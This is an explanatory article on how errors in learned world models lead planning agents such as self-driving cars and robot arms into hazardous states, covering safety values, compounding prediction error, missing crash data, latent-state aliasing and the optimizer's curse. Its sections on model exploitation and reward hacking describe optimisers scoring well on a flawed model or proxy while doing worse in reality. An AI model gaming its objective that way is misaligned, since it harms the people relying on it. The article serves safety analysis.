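# How errors in learned world models let optimising agents reach hazardous states

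## What are a world model, an optimiser and a hazardous state?

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of an agent's actions. The agent, which may be a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or a program that operates a computer, uses these predictions to compare plans before acting. Engineers build agents this way so that trial and error can take place inside the model, using only computation, rather than in the real world, where it is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Learned models are approximations, however, so an agent can pick a plan that is safe according to its model but ends in a crash or a spill.

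Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. The rest comes from control engineering.

### The parts of a decision problem

A self-driving car is on a straight road with barriers on both sides. A lorry has broken down ahead, and the car can brake or accelerate but cannot go round it. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the car's speed and its distance from the lorry. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in that state, such as brake fully. The *transition model* is the rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a dry road, a tenth of a second of full braking slows the car by about 0.8 metres per second and brings it about 2 metres closer to the lorry. The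 agent has an approximation of the environment's true transition model. Researchers often call both the approximation and the true version "the model", which can confuse newcomers.

A *reward* is a number that scores each step, say a point for every metre of progress minus a penalty for harsh braking. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state: "cruise until the lorry is 40 metres away, then brake fully" is one. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value. The value of a policy π is then the expected discounted sum

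J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or ten seconds for a car that chooses an action ten times a second. A penalty 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004 in the sum. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) combines these parts and a distribution over starting states into a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of a sequence of choices.

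An *optimiser* is any process that compares options by a score and favours the higher-scoring ones, whether or not it understands or wants anything. Examples include a planner that simulates a thousand braking patterns and executes the best one, a training procedure that nudges a policy towards higher reward, and a person who picks the best of three computer-generated routes. The person is a weak optimiser because they compare only three options.

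### Learning a world model and using it

The idea of an agent that learns its own model dates back to at least 1990, when Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, a family of designs in which one process operates alternately on the real world and on a learned model of it. One version learned a navigation task by trial and error while planning routes with the model it was still building.

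The raw material is a record of experience: what the agent observed, what it did, and what it observed next. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the usual method of fitting. The designer chooses a family of models with adjustable parameters θ, and a training procedure looks for the parameters that make the recorded outcomes most probable, by maximising

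Σ log p_θ(next observation | history so far, action)

over every step in the record. For the car, the crudest possible world model has a single parameter, the deceleration under full braking. If the record holds a thousand stops on dry roads, the fit might come out at 8 metres per second squared. A model that works from camera images has millions of parameters or more, and it often compresses the images into a shorter list of numbers, a *latent state*, and predicts how that list will change. In both cases the fit rewards agreement with what someone recorded, and a thousand dry stops contain no information about ice.

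An agent can use the finished model in two main ways. It can plan at decision time by simulating candidate action sequences from the present state, scoring the predicted outcomes and choosing the sequence that scores best. Typically it executes only the first action, then observes again and replans, so new observations correct some of the prediction error. The agent can also use reinforcement learning to train a policy on experience simulated by the model. The trained policy then acts without further simulation, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, points out that the policy can still carry biases learned from the simulated experience.

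Both methods commonly rely on what Zhu calls certainty equivalence, where the agent optimises as if the learned model were the true environment. Designers can instead make the agent allow for its own uncertainty, but certainty equivalence is the natural starting point and the simplest case to analyse.

An agent can have a world model even if none of its components is labelled as one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it comes within a fixed distance of the best possible performance on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals. An analyst can in principle reconstruct that model from the agent's choices. The original proof assumes that the agent observes the full state; *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that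 observe only part of the state and to less general agents. These results show that the agent's behaviour encodes predictions about the environment, but not whether the agent ever runs those predictions forward to compare plans, so conclusions about explicit planners should be applied to such agents with some caution.

### Hazardous states and the safety value

Designers specify harm by listing a *failure set*, the states in which harm has occurred. For the car, these are the states in which its front bumper has hit the lorry. The states just before harm are harder to pin down. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles by the bottom. If the arm yanks the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill onto the table even if it then slows down or tilts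 the bag. Just after the yank, no sweets have fallen yet and a camera would show nothing wrong.

A *hazardous state* is either a state of serious harm or one from which no available action reliably prevents such harm. Other writers use the term more broadly. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any state with some probability of leading to a loss. By that definition, almost every moving car is in a hazardous state. This is reasonable for a robot that has to report risks, but too broad for identifying when serious harm can no longer be reliably prevented.

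Control engineers locate that point with a *safety value*. They begin with a safety margin ℓ(s), a number that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value of a state s, in an environment without chance, is

V(s) = max over policies π of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ],

where s₀ = s and the later states sₜ are the ones that π produces. The formula is easiest to read from the inside outwards. Follow one policy for ever and note the smallest margin it ever leaves. Do the same for every other policy, and keep the policy whose smallest margin is largest. If V(s) is below zero, even the best policy enters the failure set at some moment, so s is hazardous. If V(s) is zero or more, at least one policy avoids failure. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, note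 that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set there is, since by definition every state outside it is beyond saving.

V depends only on the worst moment, so nothing that happens before or after a collision can offset it. The value J(π) of ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds up rewards, so enough good seconds can outweigh a bad one.

There is also a step-by-step form, which makes the computation clearer:

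V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the next state. Either the present margin is the worst there will be, or the worst is still to come and the agent can at most choose the best successor. Danger therefore spreads backwards from the failure set. A state whose every action leads to a state with negative value gets a negative value itself, then the same test applies to the states before it, and so on until nothing changes.

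The car's best policy is full braking. A car at speed v that decelerates at b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so at distance d from the lorry its safety value is V = d − v²/(2b). A negative value means that the stopping distance extends that far past the lorry. On a dry road with b = 8, a car doing 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, so at 60 metres from the lorry its safety value is +35. On ice, with b = 2, it needs 100 metres, and the safety value at the same spot is −40. The car is still undamaged and a passenger would notice nothing, but the collision is already certain. Checking only the next second would not reveal this, because the smallest margin in that second under full braking is 41 metres.

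Because real environments involve chance, "reliably" needs a precise meaning. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) assumes the worst case by adding a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that always takes its most damaging permitted value. V is then the best result the agent can achieve against that disturbance. A designer may instead tolerate a stated probability of failure, or average over outcomes, as Nakamura and colleagues do in the general version of their method. Averaging is the riskiest of these choices, because a rare disaster can have little effect on the average.

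A state is *reachable* if some sequence of available actions leads to it in the true environment. Starting from a standstill half a kilometre away, a car with an ordinary engine can be going 20 metres per second when it reaches the lorry, but not 200. Control engineers also use the term *backward reachable set* for a different concept, which *CrossSafe* (2026) defines as the set of states from which failure is inevitable, meaning those with V below zero. A hazardous state can be reachable and still avoidable. For example, a car on the icy road that starts to brake 150 metres away never enters one.

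Computing V requires a transition rule. An agent does not have the true rule, f, so it uses its learned model, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that any resulting assurance holds only in the robot's representation of the world. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simple simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Existing safety filters, which replace a proposed action with a backup action when they predict danger, relied on values learned inside that model. They did not respond strongly enough to the change, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal deliberately introduced the error in a toy environment, so their result shows how such a failure happens but not how often.

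### Three sources of bad outcomes

When an optimising agent causes harm, the fault may lie in its model, its objective or its search, and each kind of fault needs a different repair.

In the icy road example, the car's model is wrong. The car's objective gives full weight to collisions and its planner has evaluated every braking pattern, but the planner relies on false predictions.

An agent with a wrong objective can cause harm even when its world model's predictions are perfect. Suppose the lorry's driver is standing in the road behind the lorry, and the car's score penalises contact with vehicles but has no term for people on foot. The model correctly predicts that one plan will stop the car short of the lorry but hit the driver. The planner selects that plan because nothing in the score counts against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which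 performance improves by the specified criterion while behaviour violates the intended requirements, and more reliable optimisation then reinforces the defect.

Incomplete search is the most ordinary of the three. Suppose the road is dry, the lorry is 60 metres away and the planner compares five plans, all of which start braking in the last 20 metres. The model correctly predicts that every plan ends in a collision, and the objective correctly penalises them all, so the planner chooses the plan with the mildest collision. Braking at once would have stopped the car with 35 metres to spare, but the planner did not consider that plan.

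A thought experiment can separate faults in the model, the objective and the search. If giving the agent the true transition model, with everything else unchanged, would remove the harm, the model was at fault. The same test can be applied to the objective and the search. Real accidents are harder to classify because faults combine and because a sound plan can fail in execution, for instance when a brake command arrives late. In their survey, Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and they warn that a collision alone cannot establish which stage that was. They also distinguish a hazard missing from the objective from one that the objective includes but the model underestimates. These errors look alike from outside, but only the second is a model error.

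The first two faults can lead an optimiser to model exploitation and reward hacking. *Model exploitation* is preferring one policy to another because of an error in the model, when the preferred policy does worse in the true environment. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on a measurable stand-in for what the designers want while doing worse by the real standard.

### What model error adds

The central claim is that model error enlarges the set of hazardous states that plans judged safe can reach, without changing what the environment permits.

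Suppose the true environment, the starting state, the available policies and a correct failure set are all fixed. Let R be the set of hazardous states reachable from the start. For a given world model M, let H(M) be the set of hazardous states actually reached by the policies that M predicts to be safe. Each member of H(M) is a *missed hazard*. H(M) always lies inside R, because M's predictions can't change which states the car's engine and the road allow it to reach. H(M) is empty if M matches the true environment, apart from any risk the designers have knowingly accepted, but it may have members if M is wrong.

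On the icy road, a car with the correct model that is travelling at 20 metres per second approves only plans that begin braking at least 100 metres from the lorry. A car with the dry-road model approves plans that begin braking as late as 25 metres away. One such plan is to cruise until the lorry is 40 metres away and then brake, which the model predicts will leave 15 metres to spare. Three seconds before it brakes, the car passes the last point at which it could have stopped on the ice, and it hits the lorry at about 15 metres per second. The car could hit the lorry under either model, but the dry-road model rates some of the plans that lead to a collision as safe.

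An error is dangerous only if it makes a harmful plan look safe, so larger errors are not necessarily worse. A model that understates the brakes' strength by half is badly wrong, but in this example it adds no missed hazards, because it only makes the car stop too early. A model that overstates their strength by a tenth is much more accurate but does add missed hazards. On a dry road, it makes plans that begin braking 23 metres out look safe, though the car needs 25 metres to stop.

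The claim also doesn't require a hostile goal or an attacker. The car's goal on the ice is to arrive on time, and nobody has tampered with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* observes that the danger can come from the optimiser itself, since an agent trained to maximise reward under an imperfect model may discover behaviour that does well in simulation but badly in reality.

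## How does model error let an agent reach more hazards?

We can count the effect on a small grid. A robot starts at one corner of a five-by-five floor, cell (0,0), and must reach the opposite corner, (4,4). It moves one cell right or up at a time, so every route has four moves right and four moves up, which gives 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 possible routes. Cells (2,2) and (1,3) are open stairwells. The planner chooses at random among the routes that its model predicts are safe.

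After four moves the robot's coordinates add up to four, so it is on (0,4), (1,3), (2,2), (3,1) or (4,0). These cells form a diagonal that every route crosses exactly once. The number of routes through each cell is the number of ways to reach it multiplied by the number of ways to continue to the goal. For (1,3) that is 4 × 4 = 16, because the single move right can be any of the first four moves and the single remaining move up can be any of the last four. The middle cell has 6 × 6 = 36 routes, (3,1) has 16 by symmetry, and the two corner cells have one each. Of the 70 routes in total, 52 go through a stairwell.

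What the planner accepts depends only on which cells the model marks as hazardous.

| Model | Routes accepted | Hazardous routes among them | Hazardous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| Imagines a hazard at (3,1) | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Misses (1,3) | 34 | 16 | 47% |
| Misses (1,3) and (2,2) | 70 | 52 | 74% |
| Misses (1,3) and imagines a hazard at (3,1) | 18 | 16 | 89% |

When the model misses one stairwell, the planner accepts 16 more routes, all of which lead into that stairwell. On any map, when a model leaves out a real hazard, every route that this makes acceptable runs through that hazard. H(M), the set of hazardous states that approved plans actually reach, is empty for the correct model. It contains one state when the model misses the stairwell at (1,3) and two when it misses both stairwells.

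An imagined hazard, which the model predicts where none exists, does no such damage alone. It only makes the robot over-cautious, leaving it 2 of the 18 safe routes. Combining it with a missed hazard, as in the last row, is much worse. The imagined hazard adds nothing to H(M), whose only member is still (1,3), but it removes 16 of the 18 safe routes. A robot choosing at random among the routes this model accepts falls down the stairs eight times in nine, more often than with the model that misses both stairwells. The fault would also be hard to spot from outside, because this model, like the correct one, marks two cells and accepts 18 routes.

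Learned models rarely omit hazards this cleanly. They fail to predict hazards because small prediction errors add up over a long plan, because nobody recorded data near the hazard, or because the model's compressed internal state represents a safe situation and an unsafe one identically.

### Small errors that add up

Let e(t) be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after t steps, when both start from the same point and follow the same actions. The next step can widen this gap in two ways. First, the model is now predicting from the wrong place. If one step of the model can stretch the distance between two starting points by a factor of at most L (its *Lipschitz constant*), the old gap becomes at most L·e(t). Second, the model makes a fresh error, which is at most η even when it predicts from the true state. The new gap cannot exceed the sum:

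e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + η.

Starting from e(0) = 0, this gives e(1) ≤ η, then e(2) ≤ η(1 + L), then e(3) ≤ η(1 + L + L²). Adding up the series for T steps gives

e(T) ≤ η(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply ηT when L = 1. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) derives the result in this way for models that predict compressed states. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, had proved a version for environments with chance, in which L can be either the model's stretching factor or the environment's, whichever is smaller. They also showed that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so no general argument from L and η alone can improve on it.

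Suppose a robot's model is wrong by at most a centimetre per step (η = 0.01 metres) and L = 1.1. The bound is 0.57 metres after 20 steps and 11.6 metres after 50. Nearly three quarters of the 0.57 comes from errors in the first ten steps, because more steps follow to amplify them. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, point out that ordinary training gives every step the same weight despite this.

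The robot may reach any hazard that lies within the bound on accumulated error from its planned path. A plan predicted to clear a stairwell by 30 centimetres at step 20 may end in the stairwell, even if no single prediction was off by more than a centimetre. The planner could require a margin as wide as the bound, but at step 50 that margin would be wider than most rooms and would rule out nearly every plan. The bound therefore limits how far ahead the robot can safely plan.

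The region at risk also grows much faster than its radius. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has a volume proportional to r^d, so doubling the error multiplies the volume by 2^d. Between steps 20 and 50, the bound grows about 20-fold. This multiplies the area at risk by about 400 for a robot with two coordinates on a floor, and the volume by about 70 million for a drone with three position and three velocity coordinates. The probability of harm need not grow in proportion, because each run ends at one point in the region and hazards may be sparse there.

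More dimensions alone do not make a model's prediction errors compound faster. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) enlarged a simulated system from 3 dimensions to as many as 81 while limiting how much it could amplify differences between states. Models of the larger systems started with larger errors, but those errors grew no faster.

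The bound is often far larger than the actual error. If L is below 1, each step shrinks the old errors and the total never exceeds η/(1 − L). With L = 0.9 and η = 0.01, that limit is 0.1 metres, however long the plan. Errors can level off even where L is above 1, because L is the largest factor by which a gap can grow in one step, and a gap may grow briefly before it shrinks. Lambert and colleagues found that errors levelled off in models of simple stable systems, where disturbances die out without correction. The errors grew quickly near the edge of instability and became too large to plot beyond it. Where errors did level off, in most cases they did so only after the predictions had become useless for control.

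Model error also depends on how the agent behaves. Li and colleagues tested a physics-based model on a simulated running animal, training it separately on random and on skilled movement. With random actions, its mean squared error rose from 0.05 after one step to 0.32 after 100 steps and was no higher after 200. With skilled actions, the error rose from 0.28 to 11.0 over the first 100 steps, and by step 200 the simulation had broken down numerically. Their own model, which predicts the state 100 steps ahead directly, had an error of 0.45 on the skilled runs. This approach avoids feeding errors back into the model, but predictions further ahead are harder to learn.

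Fresh observations also limit how far errors accumulate. If the robot in the example measures its true position every five steps and replans from there, the bound never exceeds about 6 centimetres. However, an observation corrects the starting point of the next prediction without fixing the model. The car on the icy road always measures its distance from the lorry correctly, but it can't detect how weak its braking is until it first brakes, when it is too late to stop.

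### No data near the hazard

The bound assumes that the one-step error stays below η wherever the planner relies on the model. *ATLAS* (2026) states this condition for every candidate plan under comparison, including unusual ones. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it makes the error small only on average over recorded experience, where hazards are rare. If one recorded step in 100,000 is a collision, a model that never predicts collisions is still right about whether one occurs on 99.999% of recorded steps.

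A larger dataset helps only if it includes the relevant actions. Wang and colleagues stress that a dataset can contain many observations of a scene but little information about what a particular action would do in it. For example, a million images of a junction do not show what happens when a car runs a red light if none of them shows a car doing so.

Driving records also contain few dangerous moments that end in collisions, because human drivers usually brake or swerve in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested the effect of this gap on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in collisions. Each model received the view half a second before impact and the path the camera car actually took. Vista and GEM, two models that generate video of the road ahead, produced a collision in only 9 and 12 of the scenes respectively. Often the camera car departed from its specified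 path, for example by slowing down, or the other vehicle kept pace so the gap never closed. In some videos the other vehicle vanished. In *World Models*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already noticed parked cars disappearing between consecutive frames of an earlier model's output.

A third model, trained on about 6,200 crash clips as well as routine driving, produced the collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. Its training objective also gave extra weight to other road users, so the crash clips may not explain all of the improvement. The model also generated false collisions more often, 8% of the time on 50 collision-free clips from the same collection as the crash clips, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. *ReSim* (2025) identified a similar problem with driving data and tried another possible remedy, adding dangerous driving from a simulator.

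Models of robot arms show the same optimistic bias. In one *MiraBench* (2026) case, the instruction specified that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of a clean lift. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency more systematically. They altered successful demonstrations, for instance by weakening the grip or opening it too early, and executed the altered actions to see which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a model fine-tuned on the official training data rated 80% of 484 verified failures as likely successes. On a real arm that picked up and placed a cup, a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations predicted success-like outcomes for 90% of failures.

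Adding verified failures to the training data reduced these figures to an average of 38% over four training runs in simulation and to 33% on the real arm. A failed grasp seldom causes serious harm, but a model that cannot predict when the arm will drop a cup is unlikely to do better with a kettle, which could cause more harm if dropped.

A less optimistic model does not always predict better. In the simulated tasks, the main repaired model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%. On a different set of tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the same model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures. Similarly, a model that marked every cell of the grid as a stairwell would miss no hazards, but the robot would never leave its corner.

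### Safe and unsafe situations that share one state

A world model's *encoder* compresses camera images into a latent state. It may map two physically different situations to the same state, or the sensors may already have failed to distinguish them.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a check that reads only the latent state and the proposed action must make errors when two situations share a latent state but the same action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Suppose a certain push on a ball is safe in situation A and unsafe in situation B. The check must give the same verdict in both, so if it approves the push, it misses the hazard in B, and if it refuses, it is over-cautious in A. A more sophisticated check of this kind has the same problem, because the latent state lacks the information needed to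 tell A from B. A second encoder can recover that information only if the sensors captured it.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, ran two robot experiments on hazards that are hard to detect on camera. In the first, an arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. Colour video reveals temperature only indirectly, through melting. Over 20 trials, a safety filter using a camera-only model failed to prevent overheating 85% of the time. When the model also had infrared images, the filter lifted the pan in time in every trial.

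The second experiment used an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show spilled rice but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill chance below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model with an added touch sensor made that mistake once. The researchers chose tasks that hide the danger from a camera, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. This team and Mootz and colleagues both propose ways to measure how much a representation mixes safe and unsafe situations.

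The encoder can also discard information about a danger that the sensors do capture, without any sign of this in the training score. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove this for linear systems in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. A simple case has two variables, u and s. At every step, u doubles unless the controller corrects it, and s halves. The tilt of a pole balanced on a cart behaves roughly like u. An encoder that keeps only s has zero prediction error, because the next value is always half the present one. The latent state therefore shrinks towards zero even when an uncorrected u grows from 0.001 to more than 1 in ten steps.

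The accumulation bound doesn't reveal this defect either, because it measures distance in the latent state, where η is zero, and so misses anything the encoder has dropped. The proof shows that an encoder with the best possible training score can have this defect, but not that training usually produces one. Still, when Toso and colleagues trained models of two unstable systems, including a simplified cart and pole, controllers that used the latent state failed to stabilise either system. Their remedy is to train the encoder to keep enough information for another network to infer the agent's actions. This makes the encoder less likely to drop anything that those actions can influence.

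### From a wrong prediction to a harmful action

Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle hidden behind something else. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, so its model predicts a clear path. The planner selects that path. It may have compared the options correctly, but the predictions it used left out the obstacle. A delay in carrying out commands then leaves the robot too little time to stop.

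An error in the internal state also changes the accumulation bound, because e(0) is no longer zero. The starting error can grow by a factor of L at each step, so it adds at most L^T·e(0) to the total after T steps. With L = 1.1, a starting error of 5 centimetres can add as much as 34 centimetres after 20 steps. If the state omits an obstacle altogether, the model's predictions will omit it too, even if the dynamics are perfect.

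In their account, an error in the internal state changes the predicted futures, and therefore the estimated safety cost of each plan. The changed costs alter how the plans rank, and so which action the agent takes. That action may cause harm, and it also changes the data the agent later learns from.

An error in the model doesn't always affect the agent's action. If the robot's model has the wrong colour for the floor at (1,3), none of its verdicts on routes change, but if it omits the stairwell there, 16 do. Wang and colleagues call an error *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan is acceptable or which of two plans is safer. Whether an error is decision-critical depends on the planner as well as the model. If the planner considers only the two routes along the edges of the floor, the model could omit both stairwells without changing any decision,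 since neither route goes near them.

Few experiments follow an error through all these steps. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* follows one as far as the choice of action. A person drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. At ten moments in each of six trials, the researchers had a model generate one future in which the van kept going and another in which it braked, and a scoring rule chose between them. With Vista as the model, the rule correctly chose to keep going every time before the dummy began to cross, but chose to brake only 30% of the time once the dummy was crossing. In one example, Vista's video kept the dummy at a roughly constant distance although the van was moving forward, so no conflict developed in the video.

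The model with crash training led to braking at every moment during the crossing. Its three mistakes were all early braking, just before the dummy moved. Because a person was driving, the experiment does not show how many of Vista's wrong choices would have ended in a collision.

An agent can correct missed hazards more easily than imagined ones from the data it gathers later. If the robot on the grid survives its fall at (1,3), it has a record of the stairwell and can correct its model. It never visits the imagined hazard at (3,1), so it has no record showing that the cell is safe. After learning from its fall, the robot with the worst model in the table would mark three cells as hazards, accept only the two routes along the edges, and never find out that it was avoiding 16 safe routes.

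## How little optimisation does it take to reach a hazard?

The robot on the grid chose at random among the routes that its model accepted, and it fell 47% of the time because the model omitted one stairwell. Most planners are more selective and execute the plan with the highest rating. This favours plans whose ratings are too high, even if the ratings are correct on average.

### Why the best-rated plan tends to be overrated

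Let a plan's rating R be its true value V plus an error ε. Suppose that across all the plans a planner might consider, V and ε are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A plan picked at random is then as likely to be rated too low as too high.

Now suppose that the planner rates 100 random plans and picks the best. The variances of V and ε add up, so ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the best rating at about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. V and ε have the same distribution and contribute to the rating in the same way, so a high rating is as much a sign of a large error as of a high value:

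E[V | R = r] = E[ε | R = r] = r/2.

About 1.8 of the winning rating, or half, is therefore error. The error averages 1.1 with 10 plans and 2.3 with 1,000. Error's share of the winning rating is σ_ε²/(σ_V² + σ_ε²), where σ_ε² is the variance of the errors and σ_V² is the variance of the true values, so it exceeds half when errors vary more than true values do.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, rising to 1.54 with ten options.

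The curse does not depend on normal distributions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs only unbiased ratings. Let a be the plan with the highest rating and b the plan with the highest true value. Then

R_a − V_a ≥ R_a − V_b ≥ R_b − V_b.

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the second because no plan has a higher rating than a. The last expression averages zero because the ratings are unbiased. The first expression, which is the error in the winning rating, therefore averages zero or more.

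The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and at two standard deviations it falls to 0.21. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original simulation gave values less than half as large. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If a model overstates a robot's battery life by the same amount on every route, the error does not favour one route over another. But a shared error can still be dangerous if the planner checks plans against a fixed limit, because every route may look feasible when none is.

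An overrated plan can still be a good choice. The top-rated of 100 plans is worth 1.8 on average, half its average rating, while a random plan is worth 0, so the planner still gains by optimising. Halving every rating would remove the average overestimate without changing which plan ranks first.

The choice itself gets worse when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others, as happens when it has little data about some of them. Suppose that 90 of the 100 plans are familiar, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and 10 are unfamiliar, with an error standard deviation of 3. True values vary as before. The highest-rated familiar plan has an average rating of 2.8 and an average true value of 2.2. The highest-rated unfamiliar plan has an average rating of 4.9 because of the larger errors, but an average true value of only 0.5, so the planner usually picks the worse of the two.

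Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat the curse as *regressional* Goodhart, the mildest form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines optimise it. Their example is a basketball team chosen by height alone, whose players will be good, but not as good as their height suggests. In principle, a planner can correct for this with Bayesian statistics, by pulling each rating towards the average in proportion to its likely error. In the planning example, that means multiplying the ratings of familiar plans by 0.8 and those of unfamiliar plans by 0.1, after which the best familiar plan usually has the highest rating. But the planner must know which plans are unfamiliar and how large their errors are, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that the correction is only as trustworthy as its assumptions.

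### The arithmetic of a small search

A hazard is a more extreme case than a disappointing plan. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is hazardous and that the model rates these plans above all the others. The planner chooses a hazardous plan whenever its candidates include one. If a fraction δ of plans are of this kind and the planner draws n candidates independently, the probability of a hazardous choice is

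1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

With δ = 0.001, a planner that executes one random plan has a 0.1% chance of choosing a hazardous one. If it instead picks the top-rated of n random plans, the chance is 9.5% for n = 100, 50% for n = 693 and 63% for n = 1,000. While nδ is small, the risk is roughly nδ, so picking the top-rated of 100 plans is almost 100 times as risky as executing one at random.

The calculation assumes that draws are independent, that misrated plans always rank first, and that no later check catches the mistake. If the planner's 100 candidates are slight variations on three basic plans, the search is much weaker than one over 100 independent candidates. If the planner instead uses its first ratings to generate better-rated candidates, as many planners do, it can find misrated plans much faster than by drawing at random.

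*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same formula limits the harm from any flaw that affects only the plans in the top fraction δ of the ratings. Such a flaw can reduce the expected true value of the highest-rated of n plans by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of possible values. It therefore has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, and it also has little effect on ordinary measures of quality, which average over all plans. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of the ratings about half the time, so the quality of the other 99% is a poor guide to how well the search will do.

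The table shows what happens when hazardous plans are rarer or less overrated. In the two middle rows, the ratings of safe and hazardous plans follow normal distributions of equal width, but hazardous plans have a higher average rating.

| Hazardous plans | One random plan | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, rated above all others | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000, rated 2 standard deviations too high | 0.1% | 3% | 11% |
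| 1 in 1,000, rated 1 standard deviation too high | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000, rated above all others | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A weak optimiser is very unlikely to choose a hazardous plan if such plans are rare. If one plan in a million is hazardous, a planner would have to compare about 700,000 plans to have an even chance of choosing a hazardous one. It is less reassuring if the model overrates hazardous plans only modestly. When it overrates them by one standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 100 plans is still eight times as likely to be hazardous as a random plan.

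Hazardous plans can win even if the model usually rates them below safe ones, provided that their ratings vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked this out for right and wrong answers from language models. Let right answers have an average rating μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers a lower average μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. With normal distributions, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

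n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ].

Suppose the ratings of right answers have a standard deviation of 1 and average 2 points higher than those of wrong answers. If the ratings of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives n* ≈ 7. At 1.5, n* is about 3,000, and at 1.25 it is about 80 trillion. A small difference in spread therefore determines whether the problem affects almost every search or none. The formula also leaves out how common wrong answers are. If only one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a more careful version puts the crossover for a standard deviation of 2 at about 600,000 candidates instead of 7.

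Risk accumulates over repeated decisions in the same way as it does over candidate plans. A planner that chooses the best of 10 fresh plans 100 times draws 1,000 plans in total, so in the first row of the table it has a 63% chance of executing at least one hazardous plan. This assumes that the model's errors are independent from one decision to the next. In practice, a robot often faces nearly the same situation many times, and its model either predicts correctly every time or repeats the same mistake.

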